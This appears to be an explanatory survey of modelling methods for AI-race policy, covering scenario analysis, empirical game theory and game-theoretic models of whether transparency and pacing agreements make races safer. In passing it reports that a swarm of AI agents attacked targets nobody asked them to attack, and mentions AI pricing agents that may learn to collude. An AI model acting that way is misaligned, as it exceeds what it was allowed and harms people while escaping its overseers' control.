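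The researchers built 4,848 scenarios from every combination of 101 climate futures, four projections of housing and household water use, three assumptions about groundwater, two sets of rules for pumping water out of the delta near San Francisco, and two possibilities for WaterFix, a contentious project to move more water south. WaterFix would either open in the 2030s or not open in time to matter. For each scenario, the team ran an extended version of the district's planning model across 91 patterns of wet and dry weather from the historical record.

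The researchers counted the plan as failing in a future if shortages of more than 10,000 acre-feet (about 12 billion litres) happened more than 10% of the time before 2035. They focused on the 2,424 futures in which the WaterFix went ahead, and the plan failed in 565 of them, or 23%.

That 23% is a share of scenarios, and it has the weakness described above. The four population projections carried equal weight, and one of them, High Growth, accounted for about 350 of the 565 failures. Without High Growth the share would have been about 12%, and adding a second pessimistic projection would have raised it above 23%.

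The PRIM search produced something more useful, namely three descriptions of trouble:

- Under High Growth, the plan fails in 58% of cases. It survives mainly where rain and snow increase in all the regions that supply the district.
- Under either of the two middling projections, it fails in 65% of cases if local temperatures rise by more than about 2.5°F and local rainfall declines even slightly, unless the distant river basins become much wetter.
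- Under the lowest-growth projection, it takes a severe drying to cause trouble, with rainfall down more than 22% locally and about 12% in northern California.

The plan was far more vulnerable in the half of the futures without the WaterFix. The researchers had included those futures because they couldn't tell whether the project would survive, and the planners have since withdrawn its permit application. A study that relied on a best estimate might well have assumed that the WaterFix would open.

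The study suggests that Metropolitan watch for these conditions by tracking temperature and rainfall in each region, extending the trends, and comparing them with the thresholds, so that managers could revise the plan before shortages arrived. It did not test alternative plans, so the district learned where its existing plan was weak but not whether another plan would be more robust.

### Proposals for AI governance

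Since 2023, advocates of these methods have used online forums to publish several proposals for applying them to AI. They argue that AI governance has all the features the methods were designed to handle, including disputed models, unknown probabilities and parties who want different things.

The most detailed proposal, from 2023, starts with an agent-based model in which labs, regulators and the public interact. The model's uncertainties include how fast capabilities improve, how many secret projects exist and how much the public will push back. Its policy options include audits, licences, tracking of advanced chips and better security at the labs. The analyst would first look for scenarios with especially bad outcomes. An evolutionary algorithm would then develop policies for those scenarios, keeping any policy that no other policy beats on every measure. The analyst would then test the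 remaining policies in tens of thousands of other scenarios and discard those that work only in the conditions they were developed for.

A 2026 proposal focuses more on being ready when events move fast. It describes a consultancy, or a free software model, that would help policy organisations prepare for thousands of contingencies. If China blockaded Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips, an organisation would already know which officials to approach and with which plan. It would also have agreed in advance on signposts for changing course, the AI equivalent of Metropolitan's rainfall thresholds.

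#### Objections

The proposers concede some drawbacks. A model of something as complex as AI politics may leave out what matters most, officials may have no patience for a presentation full of scenarios and trade-offs, and large simulations take a lot of computing. The computing demand is particularly severe when language models run the agents. The insurance market described earlier had 300 firms making choices over 100 rounds, or up to 30,000 decisions in a run, so 10,000 scenarios would need up to 300 million decisions.

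Organisations that built on the same model might also make the same mistakes, whereas today the errors in their different guesses partly cancel out. An AI company could study a public model to anticipate what its critics would do.

Other objections concern the method's philosophy. One argument for the method, that calculating expected outcomes is useless without agreed probabilities, seems too strong. An official who has to decide this month whether to require licences will give some scenarios more weight than others, and choosing the ranges already weights them to some extent. One commenter accepted the need for better methods under severe uncertainty but defended combining everyone's aims into a single score, since somebody has to lose when values truly conflict. One could reply that a set of unbeaten policies at least shows who loses under each and lets the people with authority decide,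 although they must still choose one.

A harder problem for AI races is that rivals react. Rainfall in northern California doesn't depend on Metropolitan's plan, so the analyst can safely run each plan against the same list of climates. In the regret table above, the rival's choice is also a fixed part of each scenario. But at a cost of 30, a rival that sees the government's choice before it moves does best by matching it, so the scenario that made restraint look most regrettable, with a payoff of 6, would never occur. Analysts could treat the rival's way of responding, rather than its choice, as the uncertain input, but they would then need a theory of how rivals respond, which game theory was meant to provide.

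Signposts are also harder to find here than for Metropolitan, which can measure temperature. No instrument measures $c$, and developers and governments have strong reasons to conceal how close they are to a breakthrough. The 2026 proposal acknowledges that, under such secrecy, a signpost may not appear until it is already time to act.

#### Has anyone done it?

A reader who liked the 2023 proposal asked for a worked example, even a very basic one, with real inputs, real policies and conclusions about what to prioritise, and was told that none existed. Earlier modelling of AI governance had mostly used game theory or standard economics, apart from a few first attempts at simulating complex systems. The 2026 proposal still reported that no one was using exploratory modelling on AI governance.

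The insurance study had a policy to test and a working simulation, but its 14 variations changed only one input at a time. They therefore could not reveal a failure that occurs only when two inputs are bad together, as in two of Metropolitan's three trouble spots.

Schlumberger and colleagues write that decision-makers in general, not just in AI, have been slow to use these methods in real planning. They sent their survey to a professional society with more than 1,400 people on its mailing list, and the resulting catalogue of 28 guides and 16 software tools leans towards water management. Technical instructions for particular methods remain scarce, and the tools still struggle with large problems.

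## Estimating a game by simulation and then solving it

*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* combines scenario sampling with exact game theory. An analyst simulates the race, estimates each player's payoff from each combination of strategies, and solves the resulting payoff table as a game. The simulation is needed because exact game theory works badly for races too complicated to write down as formulas. Solving the game then accounts for how rivals react to a policy, which scenario sampling does badly.

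Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of this work. They argue that simulation alone is too flexible, because an analyst can get almost any outcome by choosing the right rules for the agents. Solving for an equilibrium narrows the outcomes to those that could follow if the agents chose rationally.

### The loop

The method repeats a short series of steps:

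1. Choose a few candidate strategies for each player.
2. Simulate every combination of these strategies many times.
3. Put the average payoffs in a table.
4. Solve the table for an equilibrium.
5. Search for a strategy outside the table that earns more against that equilibrium. If there is one, add it, simulate the new combinations and return to step 4.

McMahan and colleagues introduced this kind of search in 2003 as the *double oracle* method, according to *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022). The newer *policy-space response oracles* method finds each new strategy by reinforcement learning, which tries many ways of behaving and strengthens those that score higher. A strategy may then be a trained neural network, as for the attackers and defenders of computer networks in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026). The loop usually ends after a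 fixed number of rounds or when the estimated gain from deviating becomes small, according to *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024).

### A race estimated from runs

Suppose an analyst can run the repeated RAND race as a computer program but doesn't know its formulas. As before, $A=100$, $B=20$, $x=0.2$ and the cost is 10. Interim earnings are zero, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. When it arrives, a random draw picks the winner. If both countries are holding back then, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. Otherwise the winner gets 90 and the loser 10.

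The analyst starts with two strategies, always holding back and always accelerating, and runs each combination 100 times. Country 1's average payoffs might be:

| 100 runs per combination | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 57.6 | 27.6 |
| Accelerate | 71.6 | 51.6 |

The true values are 60, 26, 74 and 50, so the estimates are off by up to 2.4. Accelerating is better in both columns, and the countries are identical, so mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium.

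Now the analyst adds a third strategy, "match the rival", which is tit-for-tat with holding back as the first move. With 10,000 runs per combination, the averages typically fall within half a point of these exact values:

| Country 1's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates | Rival matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 26 | 60 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 | 52.4 |
| Match | 60 | 47.6 | 60 |

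In the last column, accelerating earns less than matching, as it did against grim trigger, so two countries that match each other are in equilibrium and never race. The smaller table, which had one fewer strategy, made a race look unavoidable because mutual acceleration was its only equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium in the larger table.

The extra runs matter because matching is only 2.4 points worse than accelerating against an accelerating rival. With 100 runs per combination, the estimates would rank the two in the wrong order about a third of the time, and the analyst would then wrongly conclude that mutual acceleration was not an equilibrium.

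An automatic search would not have found the matching strategy, because step 5 looks only for strategies that beat the current equilibrium. Matching earns less than accelerating against a rival that always accelerates, so the loop would have stopped at mutual acceleration. In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han gave their volunteers, the search would add matching to the table at the 90% cap, because there it beats constant unsafe play even against a constantly unsafe rival.

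In the RAND race, the analyst has to think of the matching strategy or change the search. Wellman and colleagues cite work that steers the search towards particular kinds of equilibrium by rewarding more than the searching player's own payoff.

### What the table guarantees

If every average in the table is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, no player at the table's equilibrium can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching to another strategy in the table. This is because staying may be worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than estimated, and switching up to $\varepsilon$ more. In the 100-run table, where the largest error was 2.4, the limit on the gain is 4.8.

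An analyst normally doesn't know the errors, but can work out how many runs would keep them small. Let $R$ be the range of payoffs in a single run, $k$ the number of payoffs in the table and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of failure. Then it is enough to run each combination

$$m\ge\frac{R^2\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

times. In the three-strategy race, payoffs range from 10 to 100 and the table has nine entries. Getting all nine within 1 point with 95% confidence takes about 23,800 runs per combination, and halving the permitted error would take four times as many.

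This formula is cautious. Wellman and colleagues tested a similar one on a two-bidder auction simple enough to solve exactly. With only 20 runs per combination, the formula allowed for errors of about 5.6, but a bidder could actually gain only 0.01 by deviating from the estimated equilibrium. They say this was partly luck. When they repeatedly resampled the same data to measure its uncertainty, the average gain from deviating was 0.24.

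Running more simulations gives no information about strategies that are missing from the table. If a search checks every possible strategy and finds no improvement, the small table's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains. In the worst case, though, the table has to grow until it contains every strategy. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) adds that an exact search is feasible only in small games. In larger ones, a learning program that finds no improvement may have missed one.

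In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman solved a simulated market for an equilibrium among a few simple trading strategies, then used a learning program to search for a better one. The program found profitable deviations, although well-tuned simple strategies earned nearly as much.

Adding strategies can also move the solution further from equilibrium before moving it closer. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies in which the gain from deviating is 3 with one strategy in the table, 4 with two, 5 with three and zero with all four.

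### More players, more combinations

With $n$ players and $s$ strategies each, there are $s^n$ combinations to simulate. If the players are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, and the count falls to

$$\binom{n+s-1}{n}.$$

If ten AI labs are treated as interchangeable and each has five strategies, the analyst has to simulate 1,001 combinations instead of about 9.8 million. At 10,000 runs each, that is about 10 million runs instead of 98 billion. Real labs and governments differ in skill, money and access to chips, so a model of an AI race would allow only part of this reduction.

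Checking a suspected equilibrium takes much less computation than finding one. If each of the ten labs uses a single strategy, the analyst needs to simulate only that combination and the 40 others in which one lab switches. Analysts can also use a few players to represent many. Wellman and colleagues mention a study that analysed financial markets with up to 216 traders as games with four or six players, and found that this added little error compared with the models' ordinary variation.

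### A stock-market study and its rebuild

Wah and Wellman (2016) used the method in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets* to study a stock that trades on two exchanges. Ordinary traders see prices across the whole market after a delay, but one very fast trader sees them at once and practises *latency arbitrage*, buying on the cheaper exchange and selling on the more expensive one.

Wah and Wellman simulated markets with 24, 58 or 238 ordinary traders, who chose from 11 strategies. Even if traders are interchangeable, the largest market has about $2\times10^{17}$ combinations of strategies. They therefore approximated each market by a game with fewer players and found an equilibrium mix of strategies for that game. They then ran the full market 50,000 times in each setting, with traders drawn from that mix.

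In the market with 24 traders and the shortest delay, ordinary traders gained 10,373 in total without the fast trader. With the fast trader, they gained 5,919 and the fast trader gained 3,487, so combined gains fell by about 9%. Wah and Wellman concluded that latency arbitrage reduces total gains from trade and makes the market less liquid, which makes it harder to trade at a fair price.

In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026), Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues rebuilt the model from its published description and ran it 500,000 times per setting. Their averages matched the originals only when all trading took place on one exchange. In the setting above, combined gains in the rebuilt market were 12,353 without the fast trader and 11,565 with it. The fast trader still reduced the gains, but both totals were higher than the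 10,425 for a single exchange, so splitting the market now looked beneficial.

Much of the difference came from the rule that decides when a trader accepts a price already on offer. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues had assumed that traders compare that price with quotes from both exchanges. In code the original team later released, traders look only at their own exchange and may pay their full valuation. Using the released rule restored the original pattern of gains almost completely, but the numbers still didn't match in any setting with delayed prices.

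The rebuild reused the strategy mixes that Wah and Wellman had computed, which may not be an equilibrium once the rule changes. It shows that the original conclusion depends on a small coding choice, but someone would have to solve the game again to learn how rational traders would behave under the other rule.

An equilibrium found this way is only as reliable as the simulator. *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets* takes an earlier version of the same model, makes the traders' behaviour more realistic, and reaches the opposite conclusion, that split markets benefit from latency arbitrage. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues note that the American stock-market regulator recently called existing market simulations too immature to guide its policies.

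### Checking one model against another

Analysts can also compare two models that different teams built for their own purposes. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) describes an early attempt. Axelrod had a program of about 1,500 lines in which villages on a grid copy customs from their neighbours and are more likely to copy those they already resemble. The team modified Sugarscape, a separate simulation of about 20,000 lines, to follow the same copying rule.

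The two programs gave statistically indistinguishable results in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the other, on a grid of 20 by 20 villages, Axelrod's program ended with an average of 16.3 cultural regions and Sugarscape with 9.2. The results differed because Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time, so some acted several times before others had acted once, while Sugarscape gave every village one turn per cycle. The discrepancy disappeared when Sugarscape also picked villages at random. The whole exercise took about 60 hours.

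Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards of agreement between models: identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions and, least strictly, the same relationships, such as more villages leading to fewer cultures. The last might be enough for a policymaker who needs only the direction of an effect, but the first rebuild of the stock-market model did not meet even that standard for total gains. Agreement is also limited evidence that a model is accurate, since two correctly written programs can share a false assumption.

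An easier check is to run the simulation on a special case with a known answer. For instance, the program for the RAND race should give an average of about 74 when one country always accelerates and the other always holds back. If 10,000 runs gave 71, the analyst should look for a bug, because chance would almost never produce an error of 3 points. Once the program passes, the analyst can add features that the formulas can't handle, such as theft of research, but the check doesn't test whether those features are right.

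*Model alignment of anthrax attack simulations* (2004) similarly compares BioWar, an agent-based simulation of biological attacks, with a simpler model of how disease progresses. The two models gave close results for the population as a whole. BioWar also generated patterns that the simpler model couldn't represent, so the comparison couldn't test those.

Where an exact model exists, the analyst can solve it at every point on a grid of parameter values, with no sampling error. Suppose the grid for the short race of Han and colleagues has nine disaster risks, from 10% to 90%. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, four of the nine risks fall in the dilemma zone, the only zone that needs a rule against unsafe work. If unsafe work is three times as fast, two do. A simulation of the same race should reproduce these results before it is relied on for a more complicated race.

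Researchers can also repeat an empirical analysis across many settings, though this takes much more work. In *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wah, Wright and Wellman (2017) estimated games in 30 simulated markets with and without a *market maker*, a dealer who continually offers both to buy and to sell. The dealer raised total gains in all but four comparisons, although ordinary investors did not always benefit.

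### Use in AI governance

No published study appears to have applied empirical game-theoretic analysis to AI governance. Wellman and colleagues list financial regulation, emissions trading and network security among its uses. The study closest to AI policy is probably *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), which estimates a payoff table by simulating AI pricing agents that may learn to collude. Research on AI regulation has instead used games specified in advance, sometimes with language models as players, as in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025).

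The technical obstacles to modelling a small AI race this way don't look prohibitive. In *Game of Phones* (2026), language models play phone scammers and the "baiters" who try to counter them. The researchers used the simulated conversations to fill in a payoff table, then solved it for an equilibrium. A study of an AI race could do the same with a few labs and governments. The first strategies it tests could include stealing a rival's research and attacking a rival before it deploys, both of which came up repeatedly in the *Intelligence Rising* games.

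The payoffs would then depend on the language model and its instructions, which changed behaviour drastically in the experiments by Pham and colleagues. The analyst would have to estimate and solve the game again for each model and set of instructions, and a conclusion that held for only one combination would be weak evidence about real labs.

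## One policy question put to several models

In September 2026, two leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Game theorists have tried to work out whether this kind of openness makes a race safer, and have reached different answers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms have more trouble pacing when they can hide their progress.

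### Why visibility matters now

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which predates the paper on pacing, starts from this exchange.

In July, employees of the leading labs published the open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios (2026) summed up the difficulty in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 4 September, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a "Mutually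 Agreed Pacing Framework".

Eight days later came the essay by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. His plan starts with evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, and who check that a lab keeps its safety commitments. Coordination among companies in democratic countries comes next, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

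The plan drew several objections. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump first responded that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

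Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace. Without them, a rival can test only the models a lab has released, and the lab may have a much stronger one in-house.

### A race with one decision

Armstrong and colleagues published their model as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

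A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and $1-e$ to each of the other teams, where $e$ is their *enmity*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at $e=1$ a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At $\mu=2$, the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

The authors solve the game under three assumptions about what the teams know.

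**Nobody knows any capability, including their own.** All teams then choose the same safety level. A team that lowers it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $es$. The cost is an extra $\varepsilon$ of disaster risk in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

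or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability $x$ now chooses

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams know that they are weak and make up for it by taking risks.

**Every team knows every capability.** Only the gap $\Delta$ between the best two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake it by choosing a little less than $s-\Delta$. That pays if $s-\Delta$ exceeds the $(1-e)s$ it gets by losing, so the leader can safely go no higher than

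$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

Two teams that know they are equal therefore take no precautions at all.

With two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e=1$, $\mu=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |

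Ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, which is why Armstrong and colleagues call information a hazard. But a government cannot stop a lab from knowing how good its own models are, so only the last two columns matter for policy. Compared with secrecy, openness raises the risk in the second and fourth rows, lowers it in the third and makes no difference in the first. At an enmity of 0.5, openness is safer as long as $\mu$ is below about 1.67.

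The number of teams can matter more than what they know. When $e=1$, $\mu=2$ and there are five teams instead of two, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%.

### Adding luck

In this model the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part in a race between two states. State $i$, with score $k_i$, wins against state $j$ with probability

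$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

where the $e$ is now the mathematical constant, and $m$ is the race's *decisiveness*. At $m=0$ the result is a coin toss. At $m=6$ a lead of 0.2, a fifth of what a state could gain by dropping all its precautions, wins 77% of the time. As $m$ grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one.

Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding, and the effect is greatest where openness did the most harm. If two states know that they are level, their payoffs imply a safety level of $2/(m\eta)$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\eta$ is enmity. The table sets that case beside one in which the leader is visibly ahead by 0.5, with enmity at 0.9:

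| Probability of disaster | No luck | $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two level states | 100% | 56% |
| Leader ahead by 0.5 | 44% | 41% |

When states know only their own capability, they respond to luck more slowly, because none of them can tell whether a rival is close. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and $\mu=1.44$, openness is the more dangerous condition when $m$ is above 6 and the safer one below. Even without any luck, the earlier formulas put the risk in that example at 49.5% either way, so the penalty for openness is confined to races that are fairly, but not perfectly, decisive. (The paper also prints a general condition for when openness is worse in a race without luck. It has a cube where the formulas give a square.)

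Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, or when those involved expect rapid progress. Both descriptions fit AI in 2026 rather well, which would make the AI race decisive enough for openness to do harm. But nobody has estimated $m$, and the threshold of 6 comes from one example.

The paper's historical cases support its model less than they seem to. In the missile race of the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, American officials believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly, as the model predicts for a state that thinks it is weak. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Under the model, a state with such a clear and visible lead should then relax, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

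The paper also considers the case where both states' precautions count equally towards the risk, instead of only the winner's. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses only 55% as much safety as before at an enmity of 0.9 (unless the limit of 1 applies). This is because a state's caution reduces only its own chance of winning the race, while both states benefit from the lower risk.

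### When progress stays hidden

Fudenberg and Koh consider a different kind of visibility. They add a fixed lag $L$ to their pacing model between a firm building a capability internally and releasing it. Until release, the rival can't see the capability, and it brings neither profit nor risk.

The firms agree to pace, with a grim trigger as the penalty for cheating. A firm that cheats gets a head start of $L$ and ends up with a permanent lead of $(1-g)L$, since it moved at full speed while its rival moved at $g$. If the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant $\lambda$, cheating is worth

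$$B(L)=\frac{1-e^{-kL}}{k}+\frac{e^{-kL}}{k+\beta(1-g)},\qquad k=r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda,$$

times the firm's yearly profit at the moment when its cheating first shows in the market. The first term covers the period before the rival's response reaches the market and the second covers everything after. Pacing is worth $1/(r-g(\alpha-\beta))$. The *critical lag* $L^*$ is the one at which the two are equal, and for any longer lag the agreement unravels.

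Take the growth rates, safety speed and discount rate from the earlier example, on the twenty-year reading. Pacing is then worth 8 years of current profit. With a risk of 3% a year, cheating is worth 7.7 if the rival notices at once, 8 if it takes 21 months and 8.4 if it takes five years. The critical lag rises steeply with the danger:

| Yearly risk above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
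|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 2.75% | 10 months |
| 3% | 21 months |
| 4% | 7 years |
| 5% or more | Pacing survives any lag |

If a lab's internal models run six months ahead of its releases, secrecy matters only where the yearly risk is between 2.5% and about 2.65%. The problem seems minor only at the assumed pace. If profits, risks and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the 3% row would become a 30% yearly risk with a critical lag of about two months, and a six-month lag would break the agreement.

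Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Shortening the lag makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't make anyone choose it.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The models differ in several ways at once, so it helps to change them one at a time.

In the worst case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams know they are equally capable and are wholly hostile ($e=1$). Both abandon safety, and disaster is certain. The outcome can change if the teams choose again in every round, as in the repeated RAND game, with a 10% chance that AI arrives in each. Both promise full safety and threaten to drop all precautions if either breaks the promise. Keeping the promise is worth 0.5 to each team. A team that reduces its safety slightly is certain to win if AI arrives before the rival notices, but gets nothing if it arrives later. Breaking the promise is therefore worthwhile only if the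 rival takes seven rounds or more to notice. If the rival notices sooner, full safety is an equilibrium, even though the race and the teams' knowledge of capabilities are the same.

The test also works in reverse. With an infinite lag, no firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model ever reacts to another, so the game amounts to a single decision. Pacing then needs a risk of at least 5% a year instead of 2.5%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what the rivals can see. Rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model can see how strong the others are but cannot reward or punish what they learn, whereas those in Fudenberg and Koh's can see whether a rival is keeping its word and can respond.

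The assumption that capability is fixed also matters. Suppose the weaker team in the one-decision model could improve, though not enough to overtake. At $e=0.5$ and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the laggard expects a payoff of 0.4. If the laggard halves the gap, the leader's safety level drops to 0.4 and the laggard's expected payoff to 0.2. The laggard therefore has a reason not to catch up, but only if it can see the leader's position. This benefit of openness can't appear in the original model, where teams don't choose their capability. It disappears at $e=1$, where the laggard gets nothing whatever it does.

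The models also differ on the effect of a large visible lead. In the one-decision model it makes the leader act safely, because the only use for a lead is to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model a lead earns money for as long as it lasts, and a leader more than about six years ahead races forever in their example. Which result holds may depend on how hostile the competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues report its result as showing that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

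The lag result also depends on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that an unreleased model is harmless. If it were as dangerous as a released one, and firms kept their internal models at the safety threshold, a firm that raced in secret would bear the risk for the whole lag before earning anything extra. In the example above, secret racing would then never benefit a firm once the yearly risk passed 2.5%, however long the lag. AI that speeds up its own development, the first of Amodei's worries, is dangerous inside the lab. That would weaken the case for using transparency to deter secret racing, though only for firms that recognise the danger. It would strengthen the case for telling the public, because no player's payoff includes the public's losses.

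#### Trust

In all these models, each rival knows that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption in *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops developing. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and learns of its rival's stop after a random delay.

Firms can cooperate by stopping together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Stopping first works better when firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped. Quick news undermines stopping together, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. In the paper's example, disaster arrives after an average of one year of racing, firms discount profit at 10% a year, and each gives its rival an 8% chance of being rational. Stopping together then works if the news takes longer than about 28 months to arrive on average,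 and stopping first works if it takes less than about 7 months. For delays in between, neither works and both firms race until disaster strikes.

This is the best argument against partial transparency, but in the example it applies only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news moves the firms directly from one kind of cooperation to the other.

### What a simulation could add

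The exact models have two players, or many identical ones, and their signals are always accurate. Real evaluators will make mistakes. Suppose five labs each face a 5% yearly chance that an evaluator wrongly reports a breach. The chance of getting through five years without a false alarm is about 28%, and under a grim trigger a single false alarm ends the agreement. A simulation could compare more forgiving responses, such as a warning followed by a second inspection. It could also include labs that see some rivals but not others, capabilities that leak through espionage, and a mixture of safe and reckless labs.

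Its inputs would include the number of labs and the distances between them, the lag between internal and released models, evaluators' error rate, how decisive the race is, how large the danger is, and whether the danger starts before release. Evaluators with inside access could measure the lag and perhaps the distances. Modellers would have to vary the rest across wide ranges.

The hardest input to specify is the rule for how a lab reacts to what it sees. Openness will look dangerous if the programmer assumes that labs cut safety when a rival is close, and helpful if the programmer assumes that they match a rival's restraint. Running the simulation many times under either rule would only reproduce the disagreement between the exact models, so the simulation needs evidence about how labs behave.

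No published agent-based simulation appears to have tested whether visible capabilities make an AI race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the word "simulate", but their program computes equilibria. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams could keep some of their choices secret, but the organisers didn't run matched games with and without secrecy. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk of a setback but not what the players could see. Repeating it with the rival's progress hidden from half the pairs would be cheap and would test this directly, at least for volunteers playing for a few pounds.

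### What to tell a government

An analyst could recommend with fair confidence that governments help rivals check whether the others are keeping an agreement. Faster detection of cheating makes restraint easier to sustain in the repeated RAND game, the pacing model and the repeated version of the one-decision race. RAND's call for audits and registries of computing power supports this recommendation. The main exception is the trap in *Racing to Ruin*, which requires extreme distrust and whose remedy is detection quick enough for one side to stop first.

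The analyst should be much less sure about publishing detailed comparisons of who is ahead, because in a close, hostile and decisive race they could push both sides to cut corners. Information about compliance can be separated from rankings to some extent. An embedded evaluator could tell a rival lab that a company is within an agreed limit without disclosing its scores, and could report a breach at once. This seems a sensible default, since little would be lost if the worry about rankings turned out to be wrong. It requires an agreed limit, which the evaluators' access alone doesn't provide.

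Transparency alone won't slow a race. Firms that think the danger is small will race even when they can see what their rivals are doing. Where pacing is possible, someone still has to propose it, and the others have to believe that enough of their rivals will join.

An official could learn from these papers only that a lab should disclose a new internal model sooner rather than later, and that the faster AI progresses, the shorter the acceptable delay. The papers don't support a specific deadline, because their critical lags depend on growth rates chosen for illustration.
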